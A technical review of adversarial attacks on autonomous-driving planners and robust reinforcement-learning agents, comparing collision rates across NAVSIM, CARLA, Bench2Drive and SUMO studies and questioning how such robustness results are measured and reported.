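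The attacker knows the whole network and changes only the front camera's image, by up to 8/255, using 20 steps of PGD. The attack's objective rewards paths that go fast and straight ahead, swerve sideways or brake suddenly. The planner picks the candidate path with the highest score, which gives no useful gradient, so the attack uses an average of the candidate paths, weighted by their scores. The test uses the path the planner actually picks.

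The three attacks compared with DERAIL have the same budget but different objectives. The encoder attack changes the network's internal description of the image as much as possible. The other two increase the error the planner was trained to minimise. One of these, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms. The table gives collision rates.

| Planner | No attack | Encoder attack | Training-error attack | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
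|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 16.0% | 29.8% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 11.2% | 30.7% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

A tester with only the three older attacks would have called GTRS-Dense robust. A narrower objective than DERAIL's can cause even more collisions. In a smaller test, removing the reward for sudden braking from DERAIL's objective raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 48.7% to 57.0%. The comparison of attacks did not include random noise of the same size, so it does not show how much of the damage depends on choosing the pixels carefully.

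The paper's "attack success rate" of 100% is much less informative than the collision rates because it counts any fall in the PDM score, however small, as a success. A patch of random colours also had a 100% success rate against GTRS-Aug on one recording, where it caused no additional collisions. The 60.4% reported in the paper's conclusion as the highest collision rate is actually the share of GTRS-DP's paths that left the road.

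### How many scenes stand behind each result

*Off the Rails* used the first half of NAVSIM's 136 test recordings. It does not state how many scenes each result is based on, but the published percentages allow an estimate. For example, collision rates of 8.33%, 16.67%, 25% and 33.33% fit a test with 12 scenes.

| Result | Probable size of the test |
|---|---|
| Comparison of the four attacks | 70 recordings |
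| Patches, all recordings | 67 recordings |
| Patches, one recording | 12 scenes |
| Choice of camera, one perturbation for all images, image filters | 10 recordings |
| Budget, number of steps, parts of the objective, transfer between planners | 79 scenes |

The tests' sizes explain some large differences in collision rates. DERAIL's collision rate against DiffusionDrive is 38.4% in the main comparison and 63.3% in the test with 79 scenes. GTRS-Dense's rate of 48.7% in that smaller test corresponds to 38.5 collisions. The extra half is probably a collision for which NAVSIM deducts only half of the NC score, so these rates may slightly understate the share of scenes with a collision.

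### Patches and attacks with less access

A patch has to work in many images, whereas the pixel attack calculates a new perturbation for each one. The researchers optimised one patch per recording and inserted it digitally on the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead. The patch covered half the vehicle's width and half its height in the image.

| Planner | No patch | Random patch | DERAIL patch |
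|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patch, used as a control, shows that covering part of a vehicle causes few collisions by itself. But the researchers tested each patch on the recording they had used to optimise it, so a patch would probably do less harm in new scenes. They also left out scenes with no suitable vehicle.

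Applying the same pixel perturbation to every image was more effective than the patches. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%. Calculating a new perturbation for each image raised the rate to 44.3%, but each calculation takes one or two seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 to 30 metres. An attacker could prepare the shared perturbation in advance.

Perturbations designed for one planner rarely worked on another. They had almost no effect on planners from a different family. Within the GTRS family, a perturbation designed for GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's collisions from 4 to 9 in 79 scenes. Smoothing the attacked images cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 44.3% to 27.2% but hardly helped the GTRS planners. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could account for it when designing the perturbation, so even the DiffusionDrive result may be too favourable.

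### Why choosing among scored paths makes a planner sensitive

Suppose a planner scores slowing down behind a lorry at 5.0 and pulling out around it at 4.9. If a perturbation lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, the order reverses and the car pulls out. A tiny change in the scores can therefore produce a completely different path. Nearly equal scores are common in a large collection of candidate paths, and the attacker needs only one dangerous path with a score close to the highest.

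This design is common among strong planners. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), whose subtitle is "Scoring is All You Need", has the highest Bench2Drive driving score of the 15 methods in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*.

*Off the Rails* also offers a mathematical argument, but it proves less than the paper concludes. If the scores differ by a margin m and each can change by at most L per unit of change in the network's internal features, a feature change smaller than m/(2L) cannot reverse their order. The paper treats any larger change as sufficient to reverse it, but L is only an upper limit on how fast the scores can change, so a larger change may leave the order the same.

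The experiments don't settle the explanation either. All four planners choose among scored paths, so there is no other kind to compare them with. GTRS-Dense has the most candidates and was the hardest to attack, while GTRS-DP has a quarter as many and had the highest collision rate. The number of candidates therefore matters less than how the planner scores them. GTRS-Dense combines several scores, including a predicted risk of collision, but so does GTRS-Aug, which did much worse.

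The paper suggests a separate geometric check that rejects dangerous paths before the car follows them. This check would help only if it got its information about nearby vehicles from a source other than the attacked image.

### What a NAVSIM collision shows about a moving car

A collision in NAVSIM means that the car would hit something if it followed one false plan for four seconds, received no new images and met traffic that did not react. A real car replaces its plan many times in that period. If it replans every half-second, it follows only the first eighth of the false plan. To cause the crash, the attack has to succeed again on the next images, which show the road from a slightly different position.

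The NAVSIM rate may therefore overestimate the rate for a moving car. In the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, patterns that often fooled a detector never made the simulated car run the sign.

It may also be too low, because errors cannot build up over a longer drive and crashes after the fourth second do not count. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also leaves out some collisions that are not the ego vehicle's fault, so if DERAIL makes the car brake to a halt and another vehicle hits it from behind, that crash does not count.

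Testers can use NAVSIM to show that a small change to an image makes a planner choose a path that leads to a collision, and to compare attacks on real images with little compute. Estimating how often the car would crash requires a closed-loop test.

### AD²: attacks in a closed loop

Sahu and colleagues ran such a test in CARLA with two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine cameras with lidar. They attacked only the cameras, at every step, every fourth step or every eleventh step. There were 20 steps per second. One attack blurs the images, another adds "ghost objects" by changing pixel values by up to 4 or 8, and the third adds coloured strips of low, medium or high severity.

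The table gives driving scores. The three numbers in each cell are for attacks at every step, every fourth step and every eleventh step.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | 0.1 / 18 / 36 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, up to 4 | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
| Ghost objects, up to 8 | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Strips, low | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
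| Strips, medium | 69.9 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
| Strips, high | 0.3 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

The driving score cannot replace a count of crashes, as two of the lowest scores show. Under continuous blur, Transfuser collided 11 times, ran three red lights and scored 0.1. Under continuous high-severity strips, it scored 0.3 with no collisions, because it got stuck about 3 metres from the start.

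Counting collisions gives a clearer result. Transfuser collided at least once in 14 of its 18 attacked runs and Interfuser in 10 of 18, while neither collided without an attack. However, all the runs used the same 1,130-metre route, apparently with one run per setting. Only the blur attack became steadily more harmful as it became more frequent. For the other two attacks, the scores rose and fell with no clear pattern, and chance could explain much of that variation.

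Interfuser scored higher in three attacked runs than in the run without an attack, where it ran out of time after 74% of the route. It has a safety controller that makes it drive cautiously, and Sahu and colleagues attribute its smaller losses to this controller.

Sahu and colleagues' detector, which checks whether the images are consistent with one another, correctly classified all 4,450 test samples, including 1,780 without an attack. Even if those 1,780 were independent, the true false alarm rate could still be about 0.17%, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 images per second. The detector was also trained on the same three attacks used to test it, and the attackers did not know about it. Sahu and colleagues leave the car's response to an alarm to future work, so the experiment does not show that detection prevents crashes.

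### Whether NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive scores

Closed-loop tests are slow, so predicting their results from NAVSIM scores would be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published scores for eight planners on both benchmarks. It measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 if two measures rank the planners identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

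| NAVSIM measure | Correlation with Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|
| PDM score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's, had a correlation of −0.36 with driving score across seven planners. The negative sign is expected, because smaller distances should go with higher scores, but the correlation could easily be due to chance.

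The PDM score is a good guide to the overall ranking, but the collision measure is a poor one. All eight planners avoid at-fault collisions in 97.8% to 99.5% of scenes, so their collision results differ little. With only eight planners, the approximate 95% interval for the collision measure's correlation is wide, from −0.4 to 0.9.

SafeDrive has the best collision measure of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. The study attributes the low driving score to penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful because the driving scores here follow Bench2Drive's rules, which omit those penalties. Running out of time could still have lowered the score.

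The study did not test any planner under attack. Attacks produce far more collisions, so NAVSIM's collision measure might be a better predictor when planners are attacked. It might also fail, because an attack has to succeed repeatedly in a closed loop. Testing the same attack on the same planners in both benchmarks would show which is true.

### An audit of Bench2Drive

Closed-loop results can also mislead. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) reran eight driving systems on all 220 Bench2Drive routes and found that the benchmark's comfort measure correlated with the time a car spent standing still (r = 0.97).

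The comfort measure divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts the share in which acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits. A stationary car always passes, but a moving car almost always fails because the program assumes 10 measurements per second when CARLA records 20, and compares values in degrees with limits in radians. Correcting these errors lowered the correlation to 0.66. Scoring comfort per stretch of road instead of per second lowered it to 0.06. Under the original measure, an attack that stops the car could appear to make the ride more comfortable.

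The audit also found, more importantly for crashes, that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the planned path. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. Two of the eight systems, UniAD and VAD, use this controller. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested both on ten routes, with and without this substitution.

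| System | Driving score, default controller | Driving score, planner's own steering |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Constant speed, no use of sensors | 48.6 | not applicable |

If false images make UniAD plan a path into the next lane, the default controller may still keep the car on its route, which would make the attack look weak. The controller could also cancel a swerve that would have avoided a crash.

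The last row shows a car that drives at 5 m/s towards the next route point and does not use its cameras. It scores almost as high as the two real systems, and no attack on its images could lower that score. A tester can run such a car on the same routes to find out how much of a planner's score under attack depends on the camera images.

### What to report from a camera-attack test

The same rules for specifying a test and counting crashes apply here, but images and planned paths call for more detail:

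- which cameras the attacker changed, which sensors stayed accurate, and whether the change came before or after the software resized the images;
- whether the attacker calculated a new perturbation for every image or prepared one in advance, how long that took, and whether the test scenes were new to it;
- how often the planner received new images, whether other traffic reacted, and whether the controller could override the planned steering;
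- the number of scenes or routes behind every percentage;
- for a patch attack, the same figures with a random patch of equal size.

A practical approach is to compare many attacks on NAVSIM first, then run the most harmful ones in CARLA with the planner steering the car. The CARLA tests need new perturbations, because CARLA's images look different from real ones and the car will reach positions that are not in any recording.

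## Why published crash rates disagree

Two studies by overlapping teams tested the same six baseline methods on the same left turn in SUMO but reported different crash rates. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025) introduced a defended agent called IGCARL, and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (January 2026) introduced one called CARRL. Under attack at ε = 0.03, a baseline named SAC_Lag collided in 83.25% of episodes in the IGCARL study and 31.83% in the CARRL study. Without any attack, another baseline, DARRL, collided in 1.50% of episodes in the IGCARL study and 18.33% in the CARRL study.

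### How the attacks and defences work

The adversaries in both studies work like Fan and colleagues' adversary. They are rewarded only for crashes, and they use a gradient search to steer the agent towards an acceleration they have chosen. In these two studies, the search takes 50 small steps. IGCARL's adversary may attack at all 30 time steps of an episode, while CARRL's may attack at no more than five, so it also has to learn when to attack. The part of CARRL's adversary that picks the acceleration is trained only on attacked time steps, because its choice has no effect at the others.

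IGCARL trains an agent against an adversary under two constraints. The first limits the collision risk of the agent's actions on true observations, using the adversary's value estimates to measure that risk. The second limits how much a perturbation can change the agent's action. CARRL uses only the second kind of constraint, and only on attacked steps. Because those steps are rare, CARRL stores them in a separate memory and draws half of each training batch from it.

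He, Huang and Lv (2024) introduced DARRL in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations* and tested it on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection. Its attacker approximates the perturbation most likely to cause a safety violation. Its defender maximises reward while keeping the change in policy and the safety cost under attack within set bounds. According to the IGCARL study, DARRL's attacker optimises each step separately and cannot plan a sequence of perturbations.

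The other five baselines did not train against attacks. They are PPO, SAC, TD3, FNI (Fan and colleagues' FNI-RL) and SAC_Lag, which adds a safety constraint to SAC.

The two tests share the specification of the left turn but differ in several other settings.

| Setting | IGCARL study | CARRL study |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's learning algorithm | SAC | PPO |
| Most steps attacked per episode | 30 | 5 |
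| Budgets tested (ε) | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 |
| Rule for other cars' speed | Not named | Intelligent Driver Model |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 for the policy, 0.001 for value estimates | 0.0001 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Training runs per method, as stated | Not stated | 5 |
| Test episodes, as stated | 200 | 500 per training run |

### The collision rates side by side

| Agent | No attack: IGCARL study | No attack: CARRL study | ε = 0.03: IGCARL study | ε = 0.03: CARRL study | ε = 0.05: IGCARL study | ε = 0.05: CARRL study |
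|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00% | 0.00% | 96.50% | 82.17% | 99.00% | 87.33% |
| SAC | 0.00% | 10.83% | 64.62% | 56.67% | 93.50% | 87.00% |
| TD3 | 22.30% | 12.67% | 45.25% | 57.67% | 76.50% | 82.50% |
| SAC_Lag | 0.00% | 3.67% | 83.25% | 31.83% | 92.33% | 50.50% |
| FNI | 0.00% | 0.00% | 49.75% | 56.33% | 93.00% | 76.67% |
| DARRL | 1.50% | 18.33% | 42.75% | 51.83% | 31.83% | 57.83% |
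| The study's own agent | 0.00% | 0.00% | 25.50% | 3.67% | 12.83% | 4.40% |

In both studies, PPO is the easiest to attack and the new agent does better than the baselines at these two budgets, but the best baseline differs. At ε = 0.03, SAC_Lag has the second-highest collision rate of the six in one study and the lowest in the other. Each study's improvement is measured against its own strongest baseline, which is DARRL for IGCARL and SAC_Lag for CARRL.

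CARRL faced at most five attacked steps and IGCARL up to 30, so CARRL's much better result in the last row does not show that it is more robust. No published result compares the two under the same attack, because the CARRL study cites IGCARL but does not include it among the baselines.

### Could the cap on attacked steps explain the gap?

The cap is the most visible difference between the attacks, and it would move SAC_Lag's collision rate in the observed direction. But a cap cannot raise the worst-case collision rate for the same agent in the same traffic.

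TD3, FNI and DARRL had collision rates 7 to 12 percentage points higher in the study with the cap at ε = 0.03, and DARRL's was 26 points higher at ε = 0.05. Unless chance or a poor search explains these results, something besides the cap must have changed. Fan and colleagues' well-timed attacks caused nearly as many crashes as attacks at every step, so it is doubtful that the cap alone lowered SAC_Lag's collision rate from 83% to 32%. The cap cannot explain why DARRL crashed more often in the capped study even without an attack.

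### Chance, and the number of runs behind each figure

The difference between 200 and 500 test episodes cannot explain the 51-point gap for SAC_Lag either. Near a collision rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 episodes and about 4 with 500.

The published percentages suggest that both teams ran 200 episodes at a time anyway. With 200 episodes, every collision rate is a multiple of 0.5%. Three such runs can average 31.83%, but the average of five runs of 500 episodes must be a multiple of 0.04%, such as 31.80% or 31.84%. In the CARRL study, 27 of the 28 collision rates fit three runs of 200 episodes. The exception is CARRL's own 4.40% at ε = 0.05, which fits the stated five runs of 500. In the IGCARL study, the figures fit five runs of 200 episodes with no attack and at ε = 0.01, four runs at ε = 0.03 and three runs at ε = 0.05. This is an inference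 from rounding, and only the teams' records could confirm it.

Both studies also report a spread after each average, presumably the standard deviation between runs. In the CARRL study, SAC_Lag's collision rate without an attack is 3.67% ± 6.35%. Three runs with collision rates of 0%, 0% and 11% would give these figures, so a single bad run may account for the whole average. Similarly, four runs with no collisions and one with a collision rate of 7.5% would give DARRL's 1.50% ± 3.35% in the IGCARL study.

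The spread also limits how far any single run can be from the average. With n runs and a standard deviation s, that distance is at most

$$\frac{s\,(n-1)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For SAC_Lag at ε = 0.03, the collision rate is 83.25 ± 1.32% in the IGCARL study and 31.83 ± 10.37% in the CARRL study. Even if each result comes from five runs, every run in the IGCARL study had a collision rate of at least 80% and every run in the CARRL study had one of at most 51%, so an unlucky run or two cannot explain the difference.

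Some of the spreads are too small to have come from separately trained agents tested on fresh episodes. In the CARRL study, PPO's collision rate at ε = 0.07 is 90.00 ± 0.00, so every run had exactly the same rate. Even if every agent had a true rate of 90%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2 points with 200 episodes, or 1.3 with 500. CARRL's own rate at the same ε is 38.67 ± 0.29, but chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2 to 3.5 points with those episode counts.

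One trained agent that repeats nearly the same episodes would produce spreads this small, and so might several very similar agents that all start from the same conditions. The CARRL study presents its agent's small spreads as evidence that the improvement is systematic, but only spreads that include the differences between training runs could support that claim. TD3's spread of 23.86 points at ε = 0.03 is more typical of agents that learned different behaviors.

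### The baselines were different agents

A name such as "TD3" refers to a training method, and each study trained its own agents with it. Four studies by overlapping teams report collision rates for this left turn at the usual traffic density without an attack.

| Agent | Fan and colleagues (2024) | *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) | IGCARL study (2025) | CARRL study (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 2% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
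| SAC | 0% | 1% | 0.00% | 10.83% |
| TD3 | 20% | 1% | 22.30% | 12.67% |
| FNI | 2% | not tested | 0.00% | 0.00% |

TD3's crash rate without an adversary ranges from 1% to 22.30% across studies. Training length may be part of the reason. Fan and colleagues trained each agent for 12,000 steps and *Sharpening the Spear* for 14,000, while the IGCARL study lists 3,000 episodes, which could be as many as 90,000 steps. But TD3's rate is lowest after 14,000 steps, so longer training alone does not explain the differences.

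The CARRL study attributes DARRL's crashes in unattacked traffic to its training under continuous attack, which gave it too few true observations. That may have contributed, but DARRL had a collision rate of only 1.50% in the IGCARL study, so a full explanation would also have to cover whatever differed between the two versions, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the behaviour of the other cars.

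### The adversaries may not have been equally good

*Sharpening the Spear* shows how much crash rates can depend on the adversary's training. One experiment compared two kinds of PPO adversary against the same agents in the same left turn, with the same budget (ε = 0.05) and cap of four attacked steps. The kind trained in the ordinary way caused collisions in 39.2% of the TD3 agent's episodes. The other kind began by imitating successful attacks from earlier adversaries, relied on them less as its own results improved, and caused collisions in 80.5% of the episodes.

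That is a 41-point difference for agents of the same type under the same limits, almost as large as the gap for SAC_Lag. The ordinary adversaries' results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 22.9 points compared with 0.6 for the guided ones. Against the PPO and SAC agents, the guided adversaries improved on the ordinary ones by only about 9 points, so testing with a poorly trained adversary can overstate one agent's safety much more than another's.

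A weak search could therefore explain SAC_Lag's low collision rate in the CARRL study, but this is a guess. The two studies differed in their attack limits, adversary algorithms, some training settings and collision rates without an attack. Because these all changed together, we can't tell from the published results how much each one contributed.

A small experiment could separate these explanations. The team would run one saved SAC_Lag agent from each study in the same traffic, first with no attack, then against newly trained adversaries with and without the cap. If the agents had similar collision rates under the same attack, the published difference would come from the attack or the traffic. If one still crashed far more often, the difference would come from the agents' training.

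### When a larger budget does less harm

IGCARL's collision rate is 4.00% at ε = 0.01, 25.50% at 0.03 and 12.83% at 0.05. For a fixed agent, the true worst case cannot fall as the budget ε grows. The drop from 0.03 to 0.05 is too large to be due to chance variation between runs, because by the formula above, the collision rate was at least 23% in every run at 0.03 and at most 16% in every run at 0.05.

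One possible explanation is that the team trained a new IGCARL agent for each budget. The IGCARL study lists the three values of ε among its settings but does not state which the agents trained with, or whether the same agents faced all three. The pattern across methods fits retraining. DARRL's collision rate also falls, from 42.75% to 31.83%, while the rates of the five baselines that did not train against attacks all rise. Training against larger perturbations may well have made the agents harder to attack.

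The other explanation is that the search failed at ε = 0.05. Each of its 50 steps changes an observed value by ε/50, so the total change reaches ε only if every step goes in the same direction. The search also has weaker gradients to follow when agents are trained to respond less to perturbations, which could explain why only the defended agents' rates fell.

Attacking the agent from the ε = 0.05 row with a budget of 0.03 would distinguish the two explanations. A collision rate near 25% would mean that the search at 0.05 missed attacks within its budget. A rate of 13% or less would suggest that retraining explains the difference.

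If one set of agents faced all three budgets, IGCARL's worst-case collision rate at 0.05 is at least 25.50%, about twice the published 12.83%. If the team retrained for each budget, the results describe three sets of agents, each prepared for exactly the budget it would face, which a real attacker would not announce in advance. In that case, the table also would not show how often the agents with the 12.83% rate crash without an attack.

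CARRL's collision rate rises with the attack budget, from 3.67% to 4.40% and then to 38.67% at ε = 0.07. The CARRL study does not state the training budget. If CARRL was trained at ε = 0.05, the jump would mean that its protection stops soon after the largest perturbation used in training. Tests at 0.055, 0.06 and 0.065 would show where the sharp rise begins.

### Avoiding crashes by not finishing

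In the IGCARL study, at an attack budget of ε = 0.03, TD3 succeeded in 3.38% of episodes and collided in 45.25%. The remaining 51.37% ended in neither, most likely because the car ran out of time. TD3 therefore had the second-lowest collision rate of the baselines but also the lowest success rate, slightly below PPO's 3.50%. FNI had a similar collision rate, 49.75%, but completed the turn in the other 50.25% of episodes.

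TD3 also had the most stable actions of any baseline in a separate test, which measured how far each agent's action moved after small changes to five observations. TD3 still failed in almost every attacked episode.

The researchers also removed the five-step cap and compared CARRL with HFRRL, a version of CARRL trained against continuous attacks. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than HFRRL's, and its success rate was 6.5% lower. If these are percentage points, like the study's other comparisons, the same calculation shows that the share of episodes ending in neither success nor collision was about 33 points higher for CARRL, so a large part of its lower collision rate under continuous attack came from turns it did not complete.

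CARRL also drives more slowly. Without an attack, it averages 10.98 m/s, compared with 12.97 m/s for PPO, and every baseline in the study averages more than 12.6 m/s. A car braking at 7.6 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from CARRL's average speed and 11 metres from PPO's. The CARRL study describes the lower speed as a reasonable trade-off for caution, and it may be, but some of CARRL's safety could come from the lower speed alone. Testing a PPO agent limited to about 11 m/s would show how much. IGCARL gives up less speed, averaging 12.57 m/s compared with 13.05 m/s for PPO in the same study.

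CARRL's average speed hardly changes under attack. It is 10.85 m/s at ε = 0.03 and 10.91 m/s at ε = 0.05. CARRL's training penalises any change in behaviour when the observation changes, so the agent may have learned to rely less on what it observes. It must still use its observations to some extent, because the larger perturbations at ε = 0.07 cause many crashes. Running the same left turn with a fixed sequence of accelerations would show how much the turn requires an agent to react to traffic.

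### What "27.9%" and "22.66%" measure

The IGCARL study reports that its agent improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative change. At ε = 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.17% of episodes and DARRL in 68.17%, so

$$\frac{87.17-68.17}{68.17}=27.9\%.$$

The CARRL study reports that its agent reduces the collision rate by at least 22.66%, but that figure is in percentage points. At ε = 0.07, the collision rate was 61.33% for SAC_Lag and 38.67% for CARRL, a relative reduction of 37%.

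The next table puts both studies in the same units and compares each new agent with the baseline that had the lowest collision rate at the same budget.

| Agent and budget | Best baseline | New agent | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL, 0.01 | 0.60% (SAC) | 4.00% | +3.40 | more than six times as high |
| IGCARL, 0.03 | 42.75% (DARRL) | 25.50% | −17.25 | −40% |
| IGCARL, 0.05 | 31.83% (DARRL) | 12.83% | −19.00 | −60% |
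| CARRL, 0.03 | 31.83% (SAC_Lag) | 3.67% | −28.16 | −88% |
| CARRL, 0.05 | 50.50% (SAC_Lag) | 4.40% | −46.10 | −91% |
| CARRL, 0.07 | 61.33% (SAC_Lag) | 38.67% | −22.66 | −37% |

The "at least" claim in IGCARL's headline does not cover the smallest attack budget, ε = 0.01, where IGCARL's success rate of 96.00% was below those of SAC (99.20%), SAC_Lag (98.50%) and DARRL (97.40%). The spreads are wide enough that IGCARL may not be worse there, but the results show no improvement. The claim also does not cover the tests at other traffic densities, where the success rates of IGCARL and DARRL differed by at most about 10%.

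CARRL's headline figure is the difference between its collision rate and SAC_Lag's at ε = 0.07, and those rates may contain a copying error. CARRL's success rate is 61.33 ± 0.29% and its collision rate is 38.67 ± 0.29%, while SAC_Lag has the same two values swapped. This could be a coincidence, but SAC_Lag's spread was 7 to 10 points at the two smaller values of ε, so a spread of 0.29 is surprising. The original records are worth checking.

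The introduction of the CARRL study also mixes results from two budgets. It gives a collision rate of 3.67%, which is from ε = 0.03, alongside a reduction of 46.1%, which is the difference in percentage points at ε = 0.05.

### A checklist for a robustness claim

1. Compare the unattacked collision rates, including those of the same baselines in other studies. A baseline that already crashes often may be badly trained.
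2. Find out how many steps the adversary could attack, and whether the team trained a new one against each finished agent.
3. Follow each agent's collision rate as ε grows. If it falls, find out whether the agent was retrained. If it wasn't, the search missed stronger attacks.
4. Add the success and collision rates. If the total is well below 100%, find out how the other episodes ended.
5. Compare average speeds, and ask whether a baseline driving equally slowly would be as safe.
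6. Recalculate the headline number from the two rates behind it, in percentage points, and look for budgets that it leaves out.
7. Count the training runs and episodes. Be suspicious of a spread smaller than luck alone would produce.
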